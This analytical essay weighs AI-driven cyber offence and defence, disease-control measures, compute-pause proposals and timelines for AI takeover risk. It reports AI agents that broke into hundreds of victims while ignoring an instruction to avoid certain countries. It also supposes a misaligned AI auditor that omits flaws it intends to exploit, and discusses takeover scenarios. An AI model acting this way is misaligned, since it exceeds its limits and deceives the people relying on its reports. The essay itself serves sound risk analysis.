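It is less clear how much of this was due to Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting one. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

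The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This gives some support to the security writer Schneier (2026), who rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*.

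The clearest improvement was therefore in the skill an attacker needs. That skill also has some use for defenders, because demonstrating an attack shows that a flaw is real, which saves people from investigating false alarms.

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read the code of these projects, and volunteers often maintain them. The table shows the status of the serious flaws as of May 22.

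| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos estimated | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired | 75 |

The 530 include 175 that Anthropic reported without checking them first, at the maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers still had weeks left before the usual 90-day deadline, and it expected many more repairs soon.

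Repairs came slowly. As of May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and maintainers had repaired 97, according to Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list for security researchers. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 repairs and another 2,096 flaws that Anthropic had reported but couldn't confirm were repaired. The backlog of reported flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 2,100, and roughly 90% of the flaws the models had found had not yet reached a maintainer. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

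Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers repaired more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but publicly available model. Open-source maintainers had repaired about a tenth as many in five months. The delay in open source therefore seems to come mostly from a shortage of people to check reports and approve changes.

Defenders also don't have long to use a head start. On Epoch AI's index, Mythos was only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. Barry found that open-weight models match the leading models in computer security after six or seven months.

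### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that in 2024 a developer noticed the first signs of a serious flaw. Nobody then knew how an attacker could use it, and every proposed repair risked breaking something else. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

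On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP using AI. Twelve days later, it reported that an attacker could use a flaw in PHP to take control of a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The PHP Foundation had PHP scanned with the AI model Mythos earlier that year, but the danger became clear only with the later reports, so one AI audit is poor evidence that a program is safe.

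The repair took another 71 days. Nearly every request to a PHP site uses the affected code, and the team also had to warn large hosting companies without alerting attackers. Word leaked online on October 20, the day before the Foundation released repairs for this flaw and a related one. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers made their first attempts on October 17, three days before the leak. They may have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

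By October 22 the network company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws. Constantin's (2026) *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, though banks in Japan went offline. Four days later, the only confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another security company had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

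This was a real success for defenders, who used AI to find the danger and mostly kept it secret for ten weeks. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, concluded that "We got lucky", because the flaws were hard to exploit. Even so, the head of Trail of Bits, a security firm that also audits PHP, said the firm had built an attack that worked reliably under normal conditions, which it kept private.

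Many servers stayed exposed after the fix came out. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) discussed with one of the Foundation's security engineers why PHP fixes reach servers more slowly than updates reach browsers. Browsers usually update themselves, while a PHP fix often has to go through a hosting company or the supplier of the server's operating system. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* reports that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, so site owners using them have to move to a newer version, which can break an old website.

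Another PHP flaw became public two days after the October repairs, before the earlier work was finished, and the PHP project was still preparing a fix on November 19, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

### Days to attack, months to install

Attackers generally exploit flaws faster than defenders patch them. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw becoming public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The credit-rating company Moody's found that flaws attackers are known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

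AI can speed up attackers further. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how, in late August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at printer-management software four days after two of its flaws became public. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. This account, which Andreessen's own firm published, counts against the view that the spread of AI will automatically favour defenders.

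| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| AI systems submitted a repair in DARPA's final | 45 minutes on average |
| Publication of a flaw to the AI-run attack on printer software | 4 days |
| Publication of a flaw to its exploitation, in 71% of cases | Up to a week |
| Maintainers repaired a serious flaw that Mythos had found | 2 weeks on average |
| Calif's report to the release of a PHP repair | 71 days |
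| Patching of a flaw attackers were known to be using | 87 days (median) |

These figures come from different sets of flaws, but they suggest where time can still be saved. Suppose attackers start after seven days and an organisation installs the repair after 87, leaving it exposed for 80 days. If AI lets attackers start after one day, the exposure grows only to 86 days, whereas halving the installation time cuts it to about 37. Defenders therefore have much more to gain from speed than attackers do, provided that they can get people to install repairs. Faster tools may still help attackers by letting many more people attack at once.

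Some evidence from earlier in 2026 was more encouraging. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used only 1% of the flaws AI had discovered. One VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping research more than attacks. However, the figure predates the attack on printer software and includes only attacks that somebody noticed. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

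Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready may also stop working. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw after he told them only roughly what it was about. If a rumour is enough for agents to find a flaw, maintainers can't safely spend ten weeks warning hosting companies.

### Proving that software is correct

Buterin expects defenders to eventually escape this race by finding every important flaw before they release the code. Anthropic also expects much safer software in the long run, but it warns of an interim period in which people find flaws faster than they fix them.

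The most ambitious way to get there is formal verification. Engineers write down exactly what a program may do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code never does anything else. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C code, after around 20 person-years of work. At that rate, the 54 million lines in DARPA's final would take about 124,000 person-years. If AI reduced the labour by a factor of 1,000, the work would take about 124 person-years, which a large company could afford.

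A proof covers only the properties the engineers specified, and it usually assumes that the chips work as designed. A verified program would also protect only the people who install it, and many website owners haven't yet moved even to a newer version of the programming language they already use.

### Disease control

Covid showed how long each step can take in medicine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first volunteer got a dose in March, but Western regulators didn't authorise a Covid vaccine until December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days. Faster testing and more factories would have saved far more time, but governments don't fund them steadily. In August 2025 the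 US health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes, worth nearly $500 million.

The other measures Buterin favours have spread unevenly. In 2023 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending at least five air changes an hour in occupied buildings, and ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard for limiting airborne infection indoors. Landlords do not have to follow either unless an authority makes it mandatory.

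Far-ultraviolet lamps kill germs in the air and appear much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, they removed about 98% of airborne bacteria. Preventing illness is harder. A randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in South Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a second analysis suggested about 12% fewer. Buterin's estimate that better air could cut transmission by a factor of four may still be right for a building with excellent equipment throughout, but this trial doesn't support it. Lamps in a care home also can't prevent infections that staff and visitors catch elsewhere and bring in.

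Wastewater monitoring has done better. The US began a national programme in 2020, and by 2024 it covered about 40% of the population. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered boosters to nearly a million children before anyone there was paralysed. They could act quickly because a polio vaccine already existed, whereas for a new disease they would have had to start looking for one.

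Screening of DNA orders shows how misleading a high coverage figure can be. Companies that make DNA can check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous germ, and an industry group whose members do this says they have about 80% of the world's capacity. But a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, so 80% coverage might hardly slow them down. Filters in 80% of the places where a disease spreads would prevent many infections, because nobody steers the virus towards the places without filters.

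Software's great advantage over all of these measures is that a company can send a repair to millions of machines within hours, which is impossible with a ventilation system or a vaccine factory. But attacks on software spread just as quickly, and each repair usually fixes one flaw. Vaccines are similarly specific, since scientists generally have to identify a disease before they can make a vaccine for it. Clean air works against airborne germs that nobody has seen before, much as verified code can block attacks that nobody has thought of. Clean-air systems are therefore worth installing early, even though installation is slow. In Buterin's story about 2042, only 60% of people respond when their air testers detect the virus, but this is enough because heavy filtering has already reduced its spread.

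Buterin accepts that deploying many of his measures quickly is unrealistic in today's world, and in his reply to AI 2027 he relies on a much faster economy to put them in place.

### A stronger attacker

Nobody has yet tested these defences against an attacker far more capable than the defenders. The PHP flaws were hard to exploit for human criminals and the AI systems they had in October 2026. A superintelligence might have exploited them reliably on the first day, as Trail of Bits said its own attack could. It might also have kept quiet about its success, in which case the reports of late October would have looked the same.

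Defenders can't easily measure how many flaws remain for such an attacker to find. They can estimate the number by comparing two searches. Suppose one auditor finds 50 flaws in a program and another finds 40, including 20 of the same ones. The second auditor found 40% of the first one's flaws, so if the searches were independent, its 40 flaws are probably about 40% of the total. That suggests about 100 flaws, including 30 that neither auditor found. But if both auditors use similar AI models, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the true total could be much higher. Calif and OpenAI found the same PHP problem on the same day, which may be a sign of this. An attacker that thinks very differently could find whole kinds of flaw that neither auditor would recognise.

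In all these cases, defenders also had access to the strongest AI systems, and as far as anyone knows, the systems reported the flaws they found. Anthropic could give Mythos to its partners first because it controlled the model. A misaligned AI auditor could leave out the few flaws it intended to exploit, much as Kokotajlo thought a misaligned AI might neglect the few defence projects that would stop it. Maintainers who already can't keep up with the reports they receive would be unlikely to notice the omissions.

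## Change the arrival date and see which claims weaken

People need months to repair software everywhere and years to refit buildings, so a good defence can fail because the attack comes before it is in place. The date may matter much less to the other premises. To compare them, we can suppose that superintelligence arrives in three, ten or thirty years (about 2029, 2036 or 2056), and that AI always takes two years to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. Keeping that takeoff speed fixed lets us see the effect of the date alone.

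### Three dates

Verdon and bayeslord's argument from evolution and thermodynamics is the same for all three dates because it doesn't depend on when AI arrives. Neither does Andreessen's argument that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. That doesn't make these arguments strong. If they are mistaken, a later arrival won't make them correct, and someone who relies on them has no reason to feel safer if AI comes late.

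The market claim is stronger if advanced AI arrives later. Suppose a serious fault takes a year to show up and for the developer to trace and correct. Developers would get three rounds of correction before 2029 and thirty before 2056. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, so obvious faults take much less than a year. But a fault that customers can't see could remain after all thirty rounds, and a later date wouldn't help a firm pay for a catastrophe.

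The arrival date by itself matters little to the balance premise. As the growth-curve example showed, starting two competing systems later doesn't change the gap between them. But a later date makes it harder to predict who the competitors will be. In December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed ones, which is some guide to 2029 but almost none to 2056.

The arrival date matters most to the defence premise. By 2029 people could fix a lot of software and put filters in some schools and hospitals. Ventilation equipment typically lasts 15 to 25 years, so most buildings will need replacements by 2056 anyway, and owners could choose better equipment for little extra money.

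### One date, two takeoffs

AI could reach superintelligence in 2036 by different paths. It might improve steadily for ten years, or stay near its present level until the middle of 2036 and then go far past humans in six months.

The sudden version weakens the market claim much more, because customers would spend more than nine years learning about the faults of AI much like today's and only six months learning about those of the dangerous kind. It also weakens the claim about balance much more, because a developer three months behind the leader has missed one-fortieth of a ten-year advance but half of a six-month one.

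Defence suffers less, because air filters installed in 2032 will work either way. But defenders would have only weak AI to help them for most of the decade, and fewer warnings that might persuade people to pay for the work. They would also have just six months to prepare for any attack nobody had imagined.

| Claim | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | Faster takeoff, same date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
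| Evolution and thermodynamics favour good AI | No date in the argument | Same | Same | Same |
| AI has no goals | No date in the argument | Same | Same | Same |
| Markets correct unsafe AI | Few rounds of correction | More rounds | Many rounds, but hidden faults may remain | Much weaker |
| Many AI systems check one another | Today's gaps are some guide | Little change | Competitors unknown | Much weaker |
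| Defence keeps ahead of attack | Weak | Stronger | Strongest, if people keep working on it | Weaker, especially against new kinds of attack |

Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, estimates the arrival date of AGI and the later stages separately in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. He gives an even chance that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in most fields within four years of AGI, but also an even chance that it will take ten years or more before AI actually does half of those jobs.

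In most of the futures Alexander imagines, superhuman AI therefore exists before human-level AI has finished spreading. That is a problem for anyone who is reassured by the world's slow adoption of technology, as Andreessen seems to be, because a hospital that takes ten years to approve an AI system doesn't slow down the laboratory building the next one.

Alexander is also very unsure about takeoff. He gives a 25% chance that within three years of AGI, people will no longer have a plausible way to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and a 25% chance that this will take more than fifty years. Two people who agree with him about 2034 could therefore expect very different amounts of time to react.

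### Buterin's answer to short timelines

Of the three men, Buterin has written most openly about how his case depends on the date. In his reply to AI 2027, he said his arguments become more compelling as timelines get longer. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. Kokotajlo disagreed with much of the reply but accepted that longer timelines leave more time to develop and install defences.

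People who work on AI safety had already used this point to criticize d/acc. They argued that 50 years would be enough to build everything Buterin wanted, but that AGI looked about three years away and superintelligence another three after that. On that timeline, they said, people also had to slow down dangerous AI, through regulations strong enough to upset powerful people. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay and conceded that it had offered only "vague appeals" against building risky superintelligence. In January 2025 he added two proposals.

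His milder proposal is legal liability, starting with users because they decide what an AI does. A user who might have to pay for any damage would want an AI that keeps asking for instructions, which Buterin considers much safer than one that acts by itself. Some users are anonymous or too poor to pay, so he would also consider liability for developers and for deployers, the companies that offer AI as a service. He adds that the average customer of an AI developer does have money to lose, so developers would want to sell products that don't get their customers sued.

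Buterin prefers liability partly because more specific rules go out of date so fast. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, Buterin considered DeepSeek V3 as good as the best models, and it had cost about $6 million. A general rule that people must pay for the harm they cause should last longer, but it may take longer to work because courts need years to settle the first cases. Fear of a lawsuit could change some decisions before 2029, though not those of armies.

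If he became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. His most advanced proposal for doing this is the chip lock that requires weekly approval. A single approval would cover every locked chip in the world, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army.

Getting the lock into enough chips would take time. If manufacturers start fitting it a year from now and the world's AI computing power doubles every year, locked chips would provide 75% of the total three years from now, so switching them all off would fall short of Buterin's 90%. Their share would pass 90% after a little over four years and reach 99.8% after ten. The lock is therefore least useful in the short-timeline world he designed it for, unless inspectors can also deal with the older chips.

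*Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's summary of the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, suggests that they could. The project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep records of their customers. The two countries would then move the chips to data centres that both could monitor. But the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, a large part of a three-year timeline.

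A pause also can't last for ever. Buterin calls both his proposals "temporary stopgaps", because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Alexander has a similar worry about Plan A but expects the problem to become pressing only after a few decades. He also fears that the agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. If Buterin is right about the five years, governments would struggle to enforce the long pause that Plan A proposes for the 2030s.

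### A model of readiness

A simple model with invented numbers can show how much the arrival date might matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a very capable AI is hostile, and that a hostile AI's chance of causing a catastrophe equals the share of defences still unfinished. If people finish about a tenth of the remaining defences each year, the unfinished share after *T* years is exp(−*T*/10), and the risk of catastrophe is 20% × exp(−*T*/10). That gives about 15% if the AI arrives in three years, 7% in ten and 1% in thirty.

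| Assumption | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 15% | 7% | 1% |
| AI doubles the speed of defensive work | 11% | 3% | 0.05% |
| A fifth of the defences can never be finished | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| People start work only two years before AI arrives | 16% | 16% | 16% |

AI that speeds up defensive work helps at every arrival date, but it can't make up for a very early one. Even if defensive work goes twice as fast, the risk when AI arrives in three years is higher than the risk when it arrives in ten years and the work goes at its normal pace. The doubling also assumes that the AI helping the defenders isn't the hostile one.

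The last row shows how much the model depends on steady effort. People didn't clean the air in most buildings after Covid, although they had the time and the technology. If they treat AI the same way, a later date would help them very little, and getting people to prepare would do more good than delaying AI.

Effort can also rise. Buterin argues that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, which is his main reason for valuing a short pause. A factor of a hundred seems too high. A new vaccine used to take around ten years, and the first Covid vaccines took less than one, which suggests a factor of about ten. With that factor, a one-year pause would lower the three-year risk from 15% to about 5%. A pause could therefore be very valuable even if he is exaggerating, provided that people use it to work with that urgency.

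The model so far leaves out the chance that something else destroys civilisation before superintelligence arrives. Alexander guesses that during a thirty-year pause, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and some kind of social decline would each have a 5% chance of doing so. Together they add about half a percentage point of risk a year. If good superintelligence would end these dangers, adding them to the basic model gives a total risk of about 16% for arrival in three years, 12% for ten and 16% for thirty. The total is lowest for arrival in about fourteen years. Alexander doesn't use this model, but his conclusion is compatible with it. He thinks a five-year pause is clearly worthwhile but finds a thirty-year pause harder to justify.

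This is a better argument against a very long delay than Andreessen's complaint about any slowing. But it doesn't support hurrying unless the risk from AI falls very slowly with time or the other dangers are much greater than Alexander thinks.

### Could an early arrival be safer?

Some people think an early arrival would be safer even without these other dangers. Sam Altman made the best-known argument for this in February 2023, in OpenAI's post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He thought AGI would be safest if it came soon and took off slowly, and he expected the two to go together because an early arrival would leave less spare computing power, which researchers call a compute overhang, for a sudden jump. The post argues that a slow takeoff is "easier to make safe" and gives society more time to adapt.

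Suppose AGI needs just one more idea, and each copy of the finished system will need 1,000 chips. If somebody has the idea when the world has 10 million suitable chips, at most 10,000 copies can run. If the idea comes ten years later and the number of chips has doubled every two years, up to 320,000 copies could run on the first day.

The example assumes that people keep buying chips for ten years while AI barely improves. Companies buy AI chips mainly to train and run AI, so they would probably buy fewer if progress stalled. The example also assumes that AGI comes from a single idea. If AI improves in many small steps, developers will use the new chips as they arrive, and there will be less room for a jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI now expects AGI to develop through steady, incremental improvements.

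A badly designed pause could still create an overhang. If Buterin's lock turned off 90% of the world's chips and people then turned them all back on, available computing power would rise tenfold overnight. Because one approval covers every chip, governments couldn't bring the chips back a few at a time. They could perhaps raise the average gradually by approving one week in ten, then one in five, but every chip would still run at full power during the approved weeks.

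More investment can also make takeoff faster. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, takeoff begins when AI reaches a fixed level of capability. If investment has peaked by then, as it might on a long timeline, spending more earlier doesn't change the maximum speed. But if takeoff begins before investment peaks, extra investment makes it significantly faster. On a short timeline, the spending that brings AGI closer would therefore undermine the slow takeoff that Altman hoped for.

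Altman's own plans soon raised this problem. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Garrison Lovely objected in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that more chips would increase the danger Altman had described a year earlier. Lovely didn't expect him to raise the full amount, but pointed out that even 1% of it would nearly double the world's annual spending on chip-making equipment.

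Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled its own chip, Jalapeño, in June. The chip is for running finished models, so it affects how many copies a developer can run at once. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* reports that in one public test Jalapeño produced more output per kilowatt than the commercial systems it was compared with.

Customers are using these chips, so Altman could reply that they aren't spare, but a company that made a breakthrough could take them back to run AI researchers. OpenAI already has a use for them, since by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026), and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The build-up of 2025 and 2026 therefore undercuts the argument, at least as a reason for OpenAI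 to hurry.

Altman also thought that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early. That was plausible when a few American companies had a long lead, but it is less plausible now that Chinese developers release models only a few months behind the best. Coordination may be even harder in ten years, though.

### Christiano's short timeline

Paul Christiano led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined the board of the foundation that oversees it. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%. He was speaking for himself, not the board.

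At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto a week earlier, he had defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running the world, when neither an ordinary person nor even a president could stop them any more than one person could stop the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

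Christiano gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and he thinks the one-year risk of AI takeover is significantly more than 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. If only a superintelligence could take over, these estimates imply that one arriving within the year would do so more than 30% of the time. Someone could accept the first estimate and still put the one-year risk at 1%, but they would have to think that a superintelligence would take over only about 3% of the time, roughly a tenth of the figure his estimates imply.

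She might get to 3% by expecting alignment to work. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will solve the problem while improving themselves. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works. But developers would still have to know which one had worked before they relied on it.

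Or she might expect AI to improve gradually, or to have little power until people put it in charge of factories and armies. Christiano expects a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's reasons for expecting this so soon include METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month.

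The mathematics is only indirect evidence about AI research. Christiano asked his audience in Toronto to imagine the same thing happening in machine learning, which he thinks is a lot like mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also called machine learning messier and more dependent on computing power. An AI can check a proof without a large experiment, but testing an idea in machine learning often requires training a model. That could make takeoff slower than he fears, although companies are spending much more on automating AI research than anyone spent on automating mathematics.

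Christiano's most urgent demand is better security. He says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their methods for improving AI. He wants developers to stop improving those methods until they fix this, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. In the readiness model, one extra year of ordinary work lowers the three-year risk only from about 15% to 13%. But Christiano mainly wants developers to be able to stop later. If a rival could steal a nearly superintelligent system, its developer would be afraid to pause even after seeing signs of danger.

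Buterin also wants AI to slow down, but he wants rivals to stay close enough to the leader for defence to work. Christiano worries that if others can keep up by stealing, nobody will be able to slow down. A theft could make the rivals more evenly matched and also make each of them less willing to stop. Buterin's hardware treaty would ease this conflict because it would slow both the thief and the victim, but it would take years to put in place, and Christiano thinks there may be only one year available.
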